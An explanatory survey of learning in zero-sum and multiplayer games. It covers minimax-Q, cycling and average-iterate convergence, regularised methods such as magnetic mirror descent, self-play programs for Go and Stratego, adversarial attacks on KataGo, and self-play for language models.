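Ordinary Q-learning does not keep separate estimates for each of the opponent's actions, and it uses the highest Q-value in the new state where minimax-Q uses $V(s')$. These differences can reverse how an agent responds to a success. Suppose a minimax-Q attacker can go left or right and a defender can guard either side. The attacker's estimates are 0 if the defender guards the chosen side and 0.6 if not, so it goes each way half the time. It goes left, finds the defender on the right and scores a goal worth 1, after which play restarts from a state with value 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for going left past a defender on the right rises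 to 0.8. The linear program then lowers the probability of going left from 1/2 to 3/7, because if the attacker kept going each way half the time, the defender would do better by guarding the left. A Q-learner would raise its estimate for going left and, all else being equal, go left again.

If players take turns, the agent can choose the action with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest reply, without solving a linear program. Littman had no convergence proof in 1994. In his retrospective, he recalls that Csaba Szepesvári later helped him state conditions for convergence that minimax-Q satisfies. He prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds an approximate model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward wherever it has too little data. This leads the agent to explore unfamiliar states, and it plays badly on at most a polynomial number of steps.

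### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple form of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one has the ball. On each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the program carries out the moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already there. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. The players then return to their starting positions, and one chosen at random gets the ball.

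He trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. In each pair, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other trained against another learner using the same algorithm. He then froze the policies and tested them against the random opponent and a hand-written deterministic program. For the last test, he used Q-learning to train a separate challenger against each frozen policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

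| Algorithm | Training opponent | Against random | Against hand-written | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax-Q** | Random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| **Minimax-Q** | Minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| **Q-learning** | Random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| **Q-learning** | Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The Q-learner with the best record against the hand-written program never scored against its challenger. Littman found that it had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against the hand-written program. Its results in the first two tests did not show how easily a challenger could beat it.

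Q-learning fails here because it produces deterministic policies, which always choose the same move in a given position. A defender who has learned any such policy can stop every attack by standing on the square the attacker wants to enter and taking the ball. An attacker who chooses randomly between standing still and stepping aside will eventually find an opening, whatever the defender does.

An optimal policy would break even, since the game is fair. The minimax-Q policies did worse, which Littman attributed to too little training. Their true worst-case performance may be even lower, because each challenger was a Q-learner with limited practice.

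Critics later asked why Littman froze the policies, since an agent that keeps learning could correct a habit once an opponent began to exploit it. He had anticipated part of this in 1994, noting that an opponent could lead such an agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. He still thinks it reasonable to want a fixed policy that plays well, but he accepts another criticism. An uncooperative opponent can keep the learner away from much of the game during training, so the learner may play very badly when a later opponent leads it into those parts.

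### Why two learners go round in circles

Solving a linear program for every state is impractical when there are many actions or when a neural network represents the policy. Both players can instead improve gradually against each other, but in rock-paper-scissors this makes their strategies cycle instead of converging. If player 2 plays slightly too much rock, player 1 moves towards paper. Player 2 then moves towards scissors, player 1 towards rock, and so on.

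A short calculation shows that they never close in on the equilibrium. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two policies, and let each action's probability grow in proportion to how much better it does than the policy's average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\big[(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\big]$$

with the signs of the rewards reversed for player 2. This is multiplicative weights, the rule that Cheung and Tao studied, in the limit of very small steps. Now follow the quantity $\sum_i \log x_i + \sum_j \log y_j$, which is highest when both players mix equally and falls without limit as any probability approaches zero. Each column of $A$ sums to zero, so player 1's half changes at the rate $-3\,x^\top A y$. Player 2's half changes at $+3\,x^\top A y$. The total stays constant, and players who start away from the equilibrium circle it at this fixed "distance" forever.

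*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) likens the distance to the energy of a physical system, which is also conserved. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a more general result for a family of learning rules in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action. From almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. With steps of ordinary size, each step overshoots the circle slightly, so the players spiral outwards.

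### Averaging the policies

Although the players circle the equilibrium, their average policy can still approach it. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, relies on this. Each player best-responds to the opponent's past play. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the same order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. An opponent could win only about 0.022 per game against that mix. After 90,000 rounds, the figure is about 0.0022.

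The actual play never settles down. After round 900 both players choose rock 61 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could beat them with paper each time. Fictitious play therefore has average-iterate convergence, meaning the average of the policies so far approaches an equilibrium, but not last-iterate convergence, which requires the current policies to approach one.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always converge in this class of game, but their speed of convergence remained unclear for much longer. It is usually measured by the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap is at most proportional to $t^{-1/2}$, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang refuted this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial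 Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed a game for every whole number $k \ge 2$ in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, with a computer-checked proof. In the game with 76 actions, $k$ is 8, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Convergence is slow partly because play proceeds in discrete rounds. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap falls as $1/t$ if players adjust continuously, a result recounted in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

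Regret minimisation is a more reliable way to use averages. A player's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average policies after $T$ rounds, and $u$ player 1's average reward. The average regrets of players 1 and 2 are

$$\max_i\,(A\bar y)_i - u \qquad\text{and}\qquad u - \min_j\,(\bar x^\top A)_j$$

Adding the two players' average regrets cancels $u$ and leaves exactly the duality gap of $(\bar x, \bar y)$. So if both average regrets go to zero, the average policies approach equilibrium. With a suitable step size, multiplicative weights drives average regret to zero at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, even though the policies themselves circle. This regret bound also holds against any opponent. Fictitious play has no such guarantee, because an opponent who can predict its next action can win every round.

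Averaging policies is easy when each one is a table of probabilities, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is not clear how to do it with neural networks. Averaging two networks' weights does not generally give a network that plays the average of their policies. This is one reason researchers are interested in methods whose last policy is good.

### Pulling the policies inwards

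Regularisation adds a small penalty that breaks the circle. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, call their version magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player with current policy $\pi_t$ and estimated action values $q_t$ moves to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

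where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term favours actions that currently do well, and the last keeps the step small. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, the magnet, which is often uniform. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\,\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and both players start close to the equilibrium. Without the magnet ($\alpha = 0$), their distance from it grows by about 0.17% per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 0.8% per step, and less than 2% of it is left after 500 steps.

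The uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium of this game. In general, the players converge to a compromise between the magnet and the equilibrium. With a uniform magnet, this compromise is a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions get more probability but none gets zero. In the version where paper counts double, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives roughly 0.39 for rock, 0.20 for paper and 0.41 for scissors, while the true equilibrium is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An opponent who always plays scissors earns about 0.017 per game against this strategy. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Sokota and colleagues prove that the KL distance to the compromise shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per step, provided that $\eta$ is no larger than $\alpha$ divided by the square of the largest payoff. Halving $\alpha$ therefore means about four times as many steps.

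To reach the exact equilibrium, one can lower $\alpha$ over time or let the magnet trail behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tried both in small card and board games. Both matched or beat counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method that minimises regret separately at each decision point, but its improved version, CFR+, performed best. They offered no proof for either variant, and later accounts disagree about what others have proved. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports convergence for both variants, most recently even for policies that assign probabilities at each decision point, as neural networks do. Holeček and Lisý, writing a month later, credit magnetic mirror descent only with convergence to the compromise. They credit convergence to the exact equilibrium to a related method, regularised Nash dynamics, which periodically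 resets the reference policy to the current one.

Another fix is to make learners "optimistic", meaning each reacts to a forecast of the next payoffs based on the latest ones. This also gives last-iterate convergence, but *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) notes that it works less well when feedback is noisy, as it usually is in reinforcement learning.

### How much experience an equilibrium takes

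So far the players have known their payoffs, but in a Markov game they must also learn the rewards and transitions from samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of samples needed when the game has $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions for the two players, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and the learner can query a simulator in any state. Estimating the whole game and then solving it takes about $H^4 S A_1 A_2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. Q-FTRL, an algorithm that chooses its samples adaptively, replaces the product $A_1 A_2$ with the sum $A_1 + A_2$. With 100 actions each, this factor falls from 10,000 to 200. No algorithm can do substantially better for two players, because some games require about $H^4 S \max(A_1, A_2)/\varepsilon^2$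 samples.

Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state by playing. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that achieves the bound with the product $A_1 A_2$ in this setting without storing a model of the game. The paper leaves open whether such a method can achieve a bound with the sum $A_1 + A_2$ instead while keeping its other advantages.

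These bounds hold even for the worst game of a given size, and they are large. Littman's soccer grid has 760 states (20 × 19 pairs of positions and two possible ball carriers) and five actions per player. For ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound that uses the sum of the players' action counts comes to 7.6 billion samples, compared with Littman's one million training steps.

### When players see only their own payoffs

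Last-iterate convergence is harder if each player sees only its own reward and not the opponent's action. Fiegel and colleagues proved that, in matrix games with this limited feedback, the duality gap of the current policies cannot reliably shrink faster than $t^{-1/4}$, whereas average policies achieve $t^{-1/2}$. At these rates, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the current policies and 100 times as many for the average policies.

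Rock-paper-scissors shows why. If player 2 plays all three actions equally often, each of player 1's actions earns zero on average, so player 1 learns nothing about which action beats which. The nearer player 2 gets to equilibrium, the less player 1 can learn from its own rewards. Convergence of the players' average policies avoids this problem because the policies they use along the way can stay uneven and informative. The problem also disappears if players see their opponent's actions, because they can then estimate the payoff table entry by entry. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in this case.

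*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extended the $t^{-1/4}$ rate to Markov games in which both players learn during one continuous run of play. The best earlier rate for this setting was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$, so a tenfold improvement took more than a billion times as many rounds. In Zhang's algorithm, each player keeps its estimates of the states' values fixed until play has passed through every state, then changes them only slightly. This gives the policies time to adapt to the current estimates before they change again.

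The proof assumes that play reaches every state from every other within some bounded expected time, whatever policies the players use. Many simple games violate this assumption. For example, if both players in Littman's soccer game stand still, they never leave their squares. The result also requires finitely many states, each with its own entry in a table.

### What neural networks leave unproved

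Nearly all of these guarantees depend on a player's expected reward being linear in its own probabilities. The reward is not linear in the weights of a neural network, so the minimax theorem does not apply to those weights. The highest reward one player's network can guarantee may therefore differ from the lowest reward to which the other player's network can limit it. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) concludes that the classical guarantees fail in this setting and that few algorithms have been proven to converge.

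The evidence that regularisation helps with networks is therefore experimental. Sokota and colleagues trained networks on two board games with hidden moves, 3-by-3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Magnetic mirror descent produced policies that were harder to exploit than those from a neural version of fictitious play. PPO, a widely used single-agent algorithm, did not reliably improve with training, possibly because of its usual settings. According to *EMAgnet* (2026), a later study of five large games found that PPO with strong regularisation towards uniform play matched or outperformed deep-learning methods based on fictitious play or regret.

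Measuring success is also harder in games of this size. Computing a true best response would have taken too much computation, so Sokota and colleagues trained an opponent for 10 million steps against each finished policy and recorded how much it won. Like Littman's challenger test, this gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, because a challenger that fails to win may have missed a weakness.

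## Self-play in large competitive games

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no program can store a table of values or solve a small matrix game for every state, as minimax-Q does. Instead, a neural network has to estimate the values, and it learns from games generated by self-play. Few theorems describe what this process produces, but programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, Stratego and other games.

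### How search improves a network

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Later programs, including KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned without any human games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo's training.

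For each position, KataGo's network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search uses both to examine hundreds or thousands of possible continuations, concentrating on moves that have a high probability or have turned out well so far in the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. KataGo therefore plays against itself with search, then trains the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who won. The next round of games uses the improved network, which also improves the search.

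### Why hidden information is harder

This kind of search assumes that the value of a position depends only on how the players continue from it. That is true in Go, but in a card game with hidden information, the value also depends on what the players would have done with other cards.

A tiny poker game shows the difficulty. Player 1 receives a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and the pot holds 2 chips. Player 1 always bets 2 more with the strong card and bluffs with a fraction $f$ of the weak ones. Player 2 sees only the bet. Folding gives up the pot, while calling costs 2 chips and wins 4 if the card is weak. On average, calling earns

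$$\frac{4f - 2}{1+f}$$

Player 2 should therefore fold if $f$ is below 1/2 and call if it is above. The same bluff with the same card wins 2 chips if Player 2 folds and loses 2 if Player 2 calls. A search that uses only the actual cards cannot determine which case applies.

The most successful poker programs keep track of every hand a player might hold, given what both players have seen. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in the board game Stratego, where the pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. A piece's rank becomes known only when it fights another piece.

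### Ataraxos step by step

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, was the first to beat the best human players at Stratego. It starts from random play and uses no human games.

Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, and each also predicts the result of the game. The first network supplies the starting boards for the second, and the results of the games train both. The second network learns only from moves that seem to have changed the expected result a lot. This cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5 and, to the researchers' surprise, also reduced the number of games the program needed.

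Ataraxos uses magnetic mirror descent to damp the cycles that self-play tends to produce. This method applies two penalties, one that keeps each update small and one that pulls the policy towards random play. Early in training the pull is strong and the updates are large, and both then shrink together, much as the convergence theorem for small games requires. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too slowly, the program remained a poor player. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

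Once the policy is final, a third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. This network is easy to train because self-play games record the true arrangement. It can then generate any number of plausible arrangements for a given position, so the program never has to list every possible one.

During a real game, Ataraxos draws a sample of such arrangements before each move. It tries each candidate move on them, lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results. It treats these averages as new training data and updates its policy once more, for this position only. It then samples its move from the updated policy. The whole procedure takes about 1.3 seconds.

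The search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, and a lead of 123 points corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the updated policy close to the network's, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The search had adapted too closely to the way its own move network plays, and other opponents play differently.

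### Results in four games

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history, played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer received $100 for each win, and he knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeatedly exploit any weakness he found. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against the program. These results are strong evidence that people cannot easily find a weakness, but 20 games give an opponent little time to search for one.

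DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, used regularised Nash dynamics. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, though Sokota and colleagues say the best players had largely left that site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. The two programs could not play each other because, according to DeepMind, the code no longer works, but they still differ greatly in cost.

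| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **Training cost at 2025 prices** | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| **Games of self-play** | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| **Training examples** | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |

The estimate for DeepNash is based partly on one developer's memory of how long training took, but an error of a month or two would hardly change a gap this large.

The same method works in other games with hidden information. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, the network without search won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, 26 games to 21. With search, the program beat him 31 to 14.

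Hanabi is a purely cooperative game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They give one another limited hints and try to reach a shared score of 25. Ataraxos set new records with two to five players, averaging between 24.41 and 24.86 points. The share of perfect games ranged from 58% with five players to 90% with three. All the players in each game were copies of the same program, so these scores do not measure how well it would play with unfamiliar partners. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos beat the best earlier program by an average of 0.20 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.015.

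### Autocurricula

Self-play gives a learner opponents of about its own strength that improve as it does. This creates a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that nobody designed, which researchers call an autocurriculum.

The best-known example is a hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Two teams moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders earned a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers stood still. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through these stages:

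1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. The seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could use them.

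The agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps. Each new use of them helped a team only because the other team had learned the previous one. Box riding also surprised the researchers. It worked because the simulator let an agent push a box while standing on it, so competition led the agents to find a flaw in the simulator as readily as a sensible tactic.

The difficulty of a game depends on the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that chooses both. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a set of environments in which the learner earns much less reward than it could have. As training progressed, the method chose mazes with more walls in a laser-tag game and tracks with more sharp turns in a racing game. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately would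 not have worked as well, because the learner could often learn more from a different pair.

### When strength goes round in a circle

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy beat the one before it, but that alone does not make the latest strategy the best. Wins between strategies can be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that only beats its latest opponent can therefore cycle through the same strategies forever while appearing to improve at every step.

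A rating hides these circles because it gives each player a single number. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings then predict an even contest between any two of them, although each pairing has a certain winner. A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. If nine more players join who always choose scissors, rock wins ten of its eleven pairings and paper loses ten of its eleven. Rock then gets a much higher rating than paper, even though paper still beats rock every time.

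According to the KataGo project's page, the people who run its training rate each network against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings may still be mildly inflated because all the opponents are KataGo networks.

### Populations of opponents

One remedy for circles is to train against many opponents at once. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, builds up a population by repeating four steps:

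1. Let every policy in the population play every other one, and enter the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a matrix game and compute its equilibrium, which is a mixture of the policies.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

If the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium plays each with probability 1/3, no new policy can gain anything against it, and the procedure stops. Ordinary self-play would have gone back to rock after scissors. In a large game, however, each round requires a full training run that finds only an approximate best response, and the population may have to become very large before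 it approaches an equilibrium.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top rank of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of agents. Its main agents played against themselves and against past members of the league. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter was useful if it found a flaw that the main agents then had to correct, even if it was not a good all-round player.

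Recent results cast doubt on whether programs need such populations to beat people. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io with only its current self as an opponent. Two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's general. The agent received a reward only at the end of each game. Random play almost never captures a distant general, so training began with the two generals a few cells apart and gradually moved them to their normal distance.

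After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public server. It was "superhuman" in the sense that it won most of its games against the two strongest human players, 189 to 67 against one and 32 to 18 against the other.

The version that played these games averaged the network weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. These were successive versions of the same network, so the usual objection to averaging weights has less force. From 4,000 rounds on, the averaged network beat the latest version at every test, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 59%. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains some of its answers to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefits of training a population with almost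 no extra computation.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

A policy that beats the best human players may still be easy to exploit. As in the smaller board games with hidden moves, the practical test is to train an opponent against the finished policy. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with early versions that searched little and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary learned to beat KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early and losing on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained again.

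The second adversary exploited a more serious flaw. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring without KataGo detecting the danger. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

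The adversary beats KataGo but plays badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had earlier argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as skill increases, but KataGo's defeat shows that they can persist far above human level.

KataGo loses because it misjudges a type of position. Littman's Q-learners lost to their challengers because their play was predictable, but that can't explain KataGo's losses. Go has no hidden information and the players take turns, so a perfect player has no need to randomise.

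### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the flaw. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case the researchers then trained new adversaries.

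| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Ring positions, December 2023 network** | 65% | 4,096 |
| **Ring positions, May 2024 network** | 56% | 65,536 |
| **Nine-round arms race** | 42% | 65,536 |
| **Vision transformer** | 78% | 65,536 |

These four adversaries all used variants of the ring attack. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, using a new method that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

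The defences were partly effective. Each defender in the arms race quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. A new adversary, trained from an early network that did not yet use the ring attack, still learned one. It won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 network. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

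But what the defenders learned did not carry over well to slightly different rings, whereas people who know the idea find the variants about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, since a program that only meets an opponent with the same blind spot gets no feedback that would correct it. This would explain why programs with different networks share the flaw, but their experiments do not test it directly. One could test it by training a Go program with PSRO, or with the regularised methods behind DeepNash, and attacking it in the same way. They also suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, because the adversaries in the arms race used 18 times as much as the defenders.

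KataGo has changed since these tests. In 2026 it adopted a transformer design, which, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, makes it misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its claim is about ordinary games. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable, so the new design alone is no reason to think that the flaw has gone. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo by two games to one in a 2026 match, but he had a two-stone head start and more time, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. The match measured the gap in ordinary strength, and only tests with newly trained adversaries could show how exploitable the current networks are.

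A program can also have weaknesses that an opponent doesn't have to create. Samvelyan used a method called MADRID to search for them in TiZero, which plays simulated football. MADRID varies the positions of the ball and the players, and keeps the situations where TiZero does much worse than a reference policy would. In one type of failure, TiZero mishandled the offside rule. The search produces a map of failures across the pitch, which is more useful for repairing a program than a single win rate.

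### Exploiting weak opponents safely

The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against opponents who play badly. If an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 per game, but the opponent can then switch to scissors and win every time.

Some compromises between exploiting an opponent and staying safe are better than others. Playing paper in a random fifth of the games, and all three moves equally often in the rest, earns 0.05 per game and risks losing at most 0.2. Playing rock with probability 5/15, paper with 8/15 and scissors with 2/15 carries the same risk but earns 0.1. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling gave a general way to find the best compromises by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow its observed habits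 with some fixed probability and can otherwise play freely. Raising that probability gives a policy that exploits the habits more but is itself easier to exploit.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2012 that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent at no risk over a whole match. The player starts with an equilibrium policy and waits for the opponent to make a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against that policy. The player can then risk up to the amount it gained from the mistake by deviating from equilibrium to exploit the opponent. This is possible in poker but not in rock-paper-scissors, where every action has the same expected payoff against the equilibrium policy.

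Both approaches need an accurate picture of the opponent, but in a large game the opponent's play covers only a tiny part of the possible situations. The opponent may also fake a habit to set a trap. Ataraxos avoids the problem by giving up the extra winnings, and its search assumes that every opponent plays as it does. It seems to lose little by this in Stratego, where it won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs. The loss would matter more in a game such as poker, where the size of a win counts.

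### Self-play for language models

Some researchers use text games to improve language models' general reasoning. In 2024 Pengyu Cheng and colleagues had a model play against itself in a word game where one side tries to make the other say a secret word without realising it. They reported better scores on reasoning tests. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to self-play on several zero-sum language games. One model played both roles and was updated using its latest games.

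*SPIRAL*'s main technical addition handles unequal roles by comparing each reward with the average for that role. Suppose the first player in a game wins 70% of the time and loses the rest, with rewards of 1 and −1. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. If the training rule compared every reward with a common average of zero, it would reinforce almost anything the model did when it moved first. With separate averages, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the updates reflect how well the model played rather than which role it had.

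According to *SPIRAL*, the resulting gains in reasoning transferred broadly and appeared in several families of models. Knowing when to bet in a card game doesn't help with algebra, so the gains must come from something more general, such as a habit of working through cases or weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Reinforcement learning on any problem with a checkable answer can strengthen the same habits, so it is unclear how much the competition contributes. Self-play does add a supply of problems that get harder as the model improves, without anyone having to write them. *MARS* (2025), a later project, trained a model on both cooperative and competitive games and reported gains on new games and reasoning tests, which suggests that exactly opposed rewards are not essential.

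## Games with more than two sides and games between teams

A game can be zero-sum without being purely competitive. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. The rewards are either all zero or −2, 1 and 1, so they always sum to zero.

If each player tosses a fair coin, a player is the odd one out and pays 2 with probability 1/4, and collects 1 with probability 1/2, for an average of 0. No player can do better by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A and B toss a single coin and both show the result, C matches them half the time and pays 2 the other half. C then loses 1 per round on average while A and B gain 0.5 each, so A and B have a common interest in coordinating against C.

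*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already identified such coalitions as the distinguishing feature of three-player games. With a third player, the zero-sum condition hardly restricts the other two. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain in total, but those two still face the same dilemma.

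### What a third player takes away

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. That guarantee fails in the coin game, where C's fair coin earns 0 in equilibrium but −1 against A and B's shared coin. *Resolving game theoretical dilemmas with quantum states* (2023) reports that −1 is the most a lone player can guarantee in this game. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) proves that, in symmetric zero-sum games, an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy withstands coalitions only if that policy earns at least 0 against all the other players acting together.

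Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. The coin game has an equilibrium in which everyone always shows heads and another in which everyone always shows tails, because a player who switches alone pays 2. If A and B follow the first and C follows the second, C pays 2 every round. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, which has infinitely many equilibria. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player independently chooses an equilibrium and picks a point from it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced.

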